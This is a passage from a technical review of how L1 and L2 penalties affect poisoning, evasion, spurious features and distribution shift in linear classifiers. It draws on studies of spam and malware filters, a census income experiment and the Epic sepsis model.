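An L2 penalty does not prevent poisoning either. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that raised ridge regression's error more than the previous best attack on every data set tried. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) covers poisoning of a linear classifier and uses eight data sets, including ones for breast-cancer diagnosis and spam filtering. The comparison between L1 and L2 still rests mainly on the experiments from 2015 and 2023.

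### Evasion when few features carry the weight

Sparse selection can make evasion easier because the attacker has fewer features to change. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), point out that a spammer can also replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling. If a filter gives weight to "money" but has dropped "cash", the spammer can write "cash" instead. The lasso is prone to this because it tends to keep only one of several interchangeable features.

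Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron email collection, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. They simulated spammers who could test a limited number of altered messages against the filter. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be larger when these spammers were present. The researchers chose the words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail, so the result concerns small feature sets in general and does not isolate the effect of an L1 penalty.

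One of their defences trains a classifier with an L1 penalty against a model of how attackers will respond. The more test messages they allowed the attackers, the more features the classifier kept. A simpler defence merges each group of interchangeable words into a single feature. It often worked well on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on another spam collection.

Another defence is to spread the weight evenly, so that an attacker has to change many features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested this by capping the size of each weight in Drebin, a linear classifier with an L2 penalty that detects harmful Android apps. With both versions set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, an attacker who knew the weights could reduce the original's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. With capped weights, the attacker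 had to change 15. The cap lowered detection only slightly when there was no attack.

This happened because the largest weight was about 2.5 in Drebin and 0.5 in the capped version, so changing one feature could lower the capped version's score by at most about a fifth as much as Drebin's. The researchers describe a trade-off between security and sparsity, since a classifier that relies on few features is easier to evade. However, they did not compare the capped classifier with a lasso.

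*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains that the best penalty depends on how an attacker can change the input. The table applies this argument to the four-cause example, where the spurious feature S summarises four causes of the score. It compares the correct causal model with one that uses only S, both scaled so that their outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show how far an attacker can move each output.

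| Limit on the attacker | What determines the damage | Four causes | S only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature can change by up to 1 | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 2 | 1 |
| The squared changes sum to at most 1 | Square root of the sum of squared weights (L2) | 1 | 1 |
| The absolute changes sum to at most 1 | Largest absolute weight | 0.5 | 1 |

An L1 penalty is best suited to defending against an attacker who changes every feature slightly, and against such an attacker the S-only model is the more robust of the two. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) also used sparsity against this kind of attack in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, but they made the data sparse before classification rather than selecting features.

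Spammers and malware writers usually make large changes to a few features. Demontis and colleagues simulated such attacks on spam and PDF classifiers trained with five penalties. Accuracy fell most slowly with a penalty on the largest weight, which spreads weight evenly. Combining that penalty with L1 made the weights much sparser, and the classifiers remained reasonably robust.

### The lasso as robust regression

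Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso gives the best possible protection against a certain kind of noise. Suppose that an adversary can alter the recorded values of every feature in the training data. The root mean squared size of the alterations to each feature can be at most c, and the labels stay fixed. For any weights w₁ to wₚ, the largest root mean squared error the adversary can cause is

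error on the unaltered data + c(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

To reach this maximum, the adversary alters each feature in proportion to the model's existing errors, with the sign that increases those errors. Feature j then adds c|wⱼ| to the error. No alteration can add more, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Minimising the worst-case error therefore means minimising the ordinary error plus an L1 penalty. The usual lasso squares the error term, but this only changes which λ corresponds to which c. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the same equivalence.

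The guarantee covers errors in each feature's values up to a limit c. It covers a change in the relation between a feature and the label only if the change is small enough to fit within that limit. The table illustrates the difference using the four-cause example at c = 0.5. It gives root mean squared errors for predicting the score, which has a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Original data | Worst alteration allowed | After S becomes independent of the score |
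|---|---|---|---|
| Correct causal weights | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lasso (0.45 on S, 0 on each cause) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| No features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the theorem guarantees, the lasso has the lowest worst-case error, which it achieves by using only S. When S is no longer related to the score, the lasso's error exceeds the guaranteed maximum and is higher than that of a model with no features. The guarantee does not cover this case, because replacing S with independent values of the same variance changes it by a root mean square of 1.41, well above the limit of 0.5.

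Removing the correlation between S and the score would take an alteration of at least 0.8. Raising c to 0.8 would allow for an alteration of that size, but the same limit applies to every feature, so the lasso would then drop the four causes as well. The theorem also holds with a different limit for each feature, so an analyst who already suspected S could penalise it more heavily than the causes.

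The guarantee also does not cover poisoning, because poisoning adds or replaces whole examples. Xu and colleagues prove that a method that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, which means that changing one training example can change its output substantially. The lasso can therefore be robust to small errors in every feature and still be vulnerable to a few poisoned files.

Adversarial training, which Adversarial LassoNet also uses, trains a model to resist small changes to its inputs, and can even increase its reliance on spurious features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) simulated linear regression with two core features and three spurious ones. Training against attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute or squared changes increased reliance on the spurious features. Training against attacks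 with a separate limit on the change to each feature, which corresponds to an L1 penalty, did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

They explain the L1 case by arguing that an attacker needs larger changes to disrupt a feature with a larger scale. That is correct for their simulation, but the L1 penalty can favour a spurious feature without a larger scale. In their test of distribution shift, if both core features have positive weights, one unit of weight on a spurious feature replaces 0.35 units of core weight at equal scales. At three times the scale, which they used for the L1 case, one unit replaces 1.05, just enough for the penalty to favour the spurious feature. In the four-cause example, one unit of weight on S replaces 1.6 units at equal scales.

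Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image networks on five data sets. These networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, especially those trained against L2 attacks.

### Deliberate and accidental correlations

The lasso treats a correlation the same way whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. Suppose a hospital has 300 scans, half of them from patients with a disease and none with a watermark. A clinic then adds 15 scans of healthy people, all with its watermark. The watermark now has a correlation of −0.21 with the disease. In a sample of this size, an unrelated feature's correlation with the disease exceeds 0.11 in either direction only about one time in twenty. An attacker who added the same 15 scans would produce the same correlation, so the lasso could not distinguish the two cases.

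Ordinary tests can miss both kinds of correlation. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), a linear model learned to rely on a single pixel planted in images of handwritten digits. Blacking out that pixel reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 77.5% on the poisoned training images, but only from 86.0% to 85.5% on clean test images. These figures measure the model's reliance on the pixel, but not how an L1 penalty would change it.

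Attack results are a poor guide to how much damage accidental correlations usually do. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most harmful files they could add to the training data. Files they chose at random and gave reversed labels did far less harm. An accidental spurious feature is more systematic than random label errors, but nobody has tuned it to damage a particular model, so its effect could fall anywhere between those of the random files and the most harmful ones.

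Evasion also depends on the classifier's weights, unlike an accidental shift such as a hospital reorganising its wards. An attacker looks for the features with the largest weights and changes them if possible, even if they were reliable before.

Spreading weight evenly across features can therefore protect against evasion and still increase reliance on an accidental spurious feature. In the one-cause example, the lasso gives no weight to S, the close substitute for the cause U, so it stays accurate when S becomes independent of U. A classifier with equal weights on U and S would be harder to evade by changing one feature, but its accuracy after that shift would be 75%.

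## Tests on real populations, and the case that sparsity protects

A classifier that uses few features has fewer that can become unreliable in a new population. This is the main argument that selection protects against spurious features, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) turn it into a theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Every emerald seen so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are green until 2030 and blue afterwards". Aaronson and colleagues prefer the first rule because it depends only on the kind of stone, while the second also depends on the date.

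### A guarantee for sparse rules

Suppose that the true labels depend on at most k of n features, in the same way in every population, and that the learner considers only rules that use at most k features. Let d be the VC-dimension of the rules available for k given features. This is a standard measure of flexibility, the largest number of examples that such rules can label in every possible way. The theorem requires the number of training examples to be at least

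C × (d + k log n) / ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed rule that fits all the training examples then has an error rate of at most ε. This holds in the training population and in any other population where the features used by the rule or by the truth have the same joint distribution. All other features may change in any way.

The proof is short. Whether the rule classifies a case correctly depends only on the features used by the rule or by the true labelling. If those features have the same joint distribution in both populations, the rule has the same error rate in both, so the classical bound for the first population also covers the second.

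Sparsity helps in two ways. The joint distribution has to stay the same for at most 2k features, and searching through n candidate features adds only k log n to the bound. With k = 10, going from 711 candidate features to 7,110 raises that term by about a third.

A second version of the theorem allows some change in the features that matter. Any event with probability at least ε in the new population must have at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r.

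The condition fails when the rule uses a spurious feature whose link to the core features breaks. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and the animal's shape is always readable. The rule "grass means cow" and the rule based on shape each use one feature and fit every example. For the grass rule, the theorem requires grass and shape to keep the same joint distribution, so it covers only places where cows still stand on grass. The condition can fail even if cows and grass are each as common as before.

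Sparsity cannot choose between these two rules, because both use one feature. In the four-cause example, a limit of one feature would favour the spurious summary over any of the causes. Sparsity does exclude rules that use an unnecessary feature alongside the right one. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, the label equals x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. A rule that reverses its answer whenever x₂ is 1 fits all the training data, but is always wrong if x₂ is always 1 in use. A limit of one feature excludes this rule, as it excludes the hypothesis that emeralds turn blue.

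Few real classifiers fit every training label, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for noisy labels. The error in the new population is at most

(opt + J) / r + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any allowed rule, and J is the lowest sum of training error and new-population error that a single allowed rule can achieve.

The bound can guarantee little, as the original cow photographs show. There, the background matches the animal in 95% of cases, and the shape matches it in 85%. A rule limited to one feature uses the background, so opt is 5%. In a new population where the background is unrelated to the animal, the shape's error is also 15%, so J is 30%. The value of r is 0.37, because photographs where background and shape disagree make up 18.5% of the training data and half of the new population. The bound on the error is therefore about 95%. The background rule's error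 is 50%, which satisfies the bound but is no better than guessing.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on the 2024 American Community Survey, a survey by the US Census Bureau. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on Californians and tested it on Texans. They kept only people in California's 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

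The standard version of the task has ten features, including age, education and hours worked. These fill 287 columns, because each category of a feature such as occupation gets its own yes-or-no column. The researchers added 19 features from other prediction tasks, which brought the total to 711 columns. They fitted the model at 17 penalty strengths on each of five random splits of the California data, using 80% for training and 20% for validation.

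The table shows 11 of the 17 penalty strengths, from heaviest to lightest. Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on people above the income threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

| Columns kept (average) | California validation | Texas | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% | 0.73 |
| 24 | 85.55% | 84.75% | 0.80 |
| 52 | 86.74% | 86.08% | 0.66 |
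| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% | 0.73 |
| 164 | 87.62% | 86.79% | 0.83 |
| 311 | 87.72% | 86.54% | 1.18 |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% | 1.49 |
| 604 | 87.72% | 85.42% | 2.30 |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% | 4.78 |
| 701 | 87.65% | 79.00% | 8.65 |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% | 10.34 |

Texas accuracy peaks at 86.8% with about 102 columns and falls to 77.3% with about 702. Over the same range, California validation accuracy varies by 0.2 points, about as much as it varies between random splits. Cross-validation in California would therefore give almost no reason to prefer the model with 102 columns to the one with 702.

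California training accuracy even rises slightly over this range, from 87.6% to 88.1%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern more generally in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions.

The best L1 penalty scored 9.5 points higher in Texas than almost no penalty. This is the opposite of what we would expect if L1 amplified reliance on spurious features, although the experiment did not track the weight on any feature known to be spurious. The benefit also had a limit, since the gap between the states stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 points at every penalty strength that kept 164 columns or fewer. Going from 102 columns to eight lowered the score by 5.1 points in both states, so the removed columns had been as useful in Texas as in the other state.

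The fall probably has more to do with the size of the weights than with the number of columns used. The last two models in the table use almost the same number of columns, but the final one has a penalty 20 times lighter and scores 1.7 points lower in Texas. From 604 to 702 columns, an increase of only 16%, the penalty becomes a thousand times lighter and 8.1 of the 9.5 points are lost. An L2 penalty also limits the size of the weights, but the researchers did not test one.

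#### Columns that differ between the states

Part of the fall may come from how the researchers matched the two states' columns. They encoded each state's categories separately, then dropped the categories found only in Texas and gave every Texan a zero for those found only in California.

The 19 added features include codes for the areas where people live and work. The Census Bureau numbers these areas separately within each state, so a code used in both states refers to different places. The added features fill 424 columns, and the area codes probably fill most of these, because most of the features have only a few categories.

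A lightly penalised model could fail on such columns even if the areas had nothing to do with income. Every Californian has a 1 in exactly one home-area column, so adding 1 to the weight on each of these columns and subtracting 1 from the model's constant term leaves every Californian's score unchanged. A Texan whose code does not exist in California has a 0 in all of these columns, so the same change lowers their score by 1. An L1 penalty discourages such offsets because they increase the total weight, but with almost no penalty they can arise by accident. A column for the state itself would cause the same problem, since it is constant in California and has a different value in Texas, like x₂ in the counterexample.

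If this explains much of the fall, the penalty mainly protected the model from columns that should not have been included. Removing the area and state codes and refitting the models would test this.

Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas. They measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. For a yes-or-no column, this is the difference in the share of people with a 1. The largest difference among the kept columns jumped when around 100 were kept, near the point where Texas accuracy peaked. But their theorem concerns the joint distribution of the features the model uses and the features the true label depends on, and nobody knows which features the true label depends on. The largest difference also tends to rise as more columns are kept, even if those columns do no harm.

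### Causes against all available features

Another way to protect a classifier would be to use only features that cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has data from several populations, so they could train models on some and test them on others.

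The researchers sorted the features using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too. In five tasks, they identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. For diabetes, the four causal features include education and former smoking, the wider set adds features such as obesity, and the anti-causal features include high blood pressure.

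In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training populations and the new ones. In seven tasks, models using only causal features did little more than predict the more common class. Accuracy also fell significantly less in the new populations with all the features than with only the causal ones in seven tasks. It fell less with only the causal features in just one task, hospital mortality, where the model using them predicted the more common class for everyone.

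Features caused by the outcome, used alone, did no better in the training populations than always predicting the same class, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new populations. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new populations in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain their findings. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these feature sets beat the full set. The exception was in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where removing the skill that the question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy in new populations.

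The comparison partly reflects how much information each set contains. For hospital mortality, the strict causal set has only five of the 7,491 features. In some tasks the wider set is nearly the full set, with 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 25 of the 28 for food stamps. It is therefore unsurprising that the accuracy drops for these two sets were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

#### Why the causes did not win

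Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. For three tasks where the causal features had done especially badly, they compared how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between populations. In the income data, the relation changed a great deal for race and place of birth, both labelled causal, but barely changed for many features labelled non-causal. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or unmeasured variables affect both the features and the outcome.

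They also simulated an outcome of the form

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise

where x is the causal feature, the r's are the features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and the model with x alone did better when s changed to −1.

If the features are uncorrelated, one can work out where the advantage changes hands. The full model's extra error is proportional to (1 − s)², and the extra error from leaving out the r's is proportional to s². Leaving them out therefore helps only when s falls below one half. A link that keeps more than half of its strength is still worth using. (The equation makes y depend on the r's, so they behave like causes whose effects change, but the same trade-off applies to any feature whose weight in the best model changes in this way.)

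In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders (unmeasured common causes). When a confounder's distribution differs between populations, the relation between a cause and the outcome can appear to differ too. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every population, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Adding a feature that tracked the hidden confounder improved predictions in new populations, even though that feature did not cause the outcome.

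Accuracy figures in *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of the same research, suggest that the causal models did worse mainly because their feature list was so strict. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 69.9% in new populations with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network scored 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% with the same three sets. Adding the remaining features to the arguably causal ones made little difference to either model.

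The tests may also have lacked harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks do not include the changes in spurious correlations that would reduce accuracy. Without such changes, a model can rely on a spurious feature and still score well in every test population. Averages can also hide harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that a strong overall link between accuracy on familiar and new data can result from pooling different kinds of examples. Nastl and Hardt compared overall accuracy, so their results do not rule out harm to particular groups.

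#### What this implies for selecting by cause

These results count against deleting every feature that is not a known cause. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory behind causal selection, but they doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its conditions, such as including all the causes. In their simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong.

Nastl and Hardt's results do not show that an analyst can safely ignore spurious features, or that the lasso selects the right features. They compared hand-chosen sets of features, not models with and without an L1 penalty. Most of their full feature sets were also modest lists of interpretable features, unlike the 711 columns in the income experiment. An analyst could reasonably keep a feature that is a stable effect of the outcome and still remove a state's area codes.

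A small labelled sample from the new population can help decide which features to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a skin cancer model that will be used on a population with a different mix of skin tones. The known causes are safe to use, but one group of symptoms is unsafe because it depends on skin tone. A second group may or may not have changed, so the analyst can train two models on the large original data set, one with only the causes and one that adds the second group of symptoms, and use the new sample to choose between them.

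For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how large that sample must be. Their method can exploit the better candidate when that candidate's error in the new population is lower by at least about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the number of new examples. They also prove that no method can reliably do so when the margin is much smaller. Simple cross-validation may need a margin of about 1/√n. With 100 new examples, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, their method needs a margin of 0.01 and cross-validation may need 0.1.

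In their model, large shifts produce large margins, so knowing the causes helps most when the populations differ strongly. When the populations differ little, the candidates perform too similarly to tell apart from the sample, but choosing the wrong one also does less harm.

### Features for several populations

Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder's method for shortening surveys addresses a different problem, where an organisation must choose one set of questions for several known populations. Swaroop and colleagues choose the k features that minimise

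the largest, over all populations, of (error of the best model trained on that population with those k features)

Testing every set of features would take too long, so the method adds random noise to each feature. Heavy noise hides a feature almost completely. The method searches for noise levels that keep the worst population's error low, then selects the k features with the least noise.

Their first simulation has 15 features and three populations, A, B and C, with 40%, 35% and 25% of the data. The first feature, X₀, has an effect of +8 in A and −8 in B. Four other features have opposite effects in A and B, and the rest matter in only one population or not at all. The table gives the error of a neural network trained separately in each population on five selected features. A model with no features would have an error of about 1.

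| Selection method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on pooled data | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Lasso that gives more weight to the worst population | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Swaroop and colleagues' method | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The lasso does badly in A because opposite effects nearly cancel in the pooled data. The average effect of X₀ is 0.4 × 8 − 0.35 × 8 = 0.4. A feature with an effect of 8 in B alone has an average effect of 2.8, so the lasso is more likely to select it. Its errors match those expected if it selected two features that matter only in B, three that matter only in C, and none that matter in A.

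The new method ranked X₀ first in all three runs, although X₀ would mislead a classifier moved from A to B. This is consistent with the objective, which allows a new model for each population, so each model can learn the right sign for X₀. The method finds features that are informative in every population, even if their relation to the outcome differs between populations. A single classifier that has to work in both A and B would be safer without X₀, which the lasso left out.

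The method also beat the lasso on real data, though its largest gain is hard to interpret. The task was to predict household income from seven of 18 features in survey data from California, Florida and New York. The lasso's features explained 36% to 43% of the variance, and the new method's explained 97% to 99%. Seven ordinary survey answers are unlikely to predict income that well, so the new method may have selected another measure of income that nearly copies the outcome. Swaroop and colleagues do not list the selected features.

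A second data set, on individual income, gave more plausible gains. Using five of its 44 columns, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.8% for women and from 71.6% to 78.6% for men. In another simulation, ten of 50 features mattered and each method could select ten. In one population, the lasso had an error of 0.004 and the new method had an error of 0.127.

All these tests used the same populations to select features and to measure accuracy. They therefore show how well each method balances those populations, but not whether it protects a classifier in a new one.

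### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model is a deployed classifier that may have relied on a spurious feature. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, built it to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) describes it only as a penalised logistic regression, without saying whether the penalty was L1, L2 or a mixture. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

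The health news outlet STAT reported in 2021 that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics for sepsis after they suspect an infection, so an order predicts the diagnosis well in past records but cannot give an early warning, much as with the tests in the earlier hospital example.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the model's performance before doctors acted. Across 77,582 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but some of those predictions came after doctors had recognised the illness. Without them, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance.

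This fall is consistent with reliance on doctors' decisions, but we cannot tell from it how much the penalty contributed. An unpenalised model would probably have used antibiotic orders too. Patients are also harder to tell apart early in an illness, so some of the fall would occur with any model. Nastl and Hardt's sepsis task does not help, because it uses a public research data set and different models. To measure the penalty's effect, someone would have to refit Epic's model on its original training records with and without the penalty, then compare the weights on treatment orders and the accuracy of predictions made before treatment.
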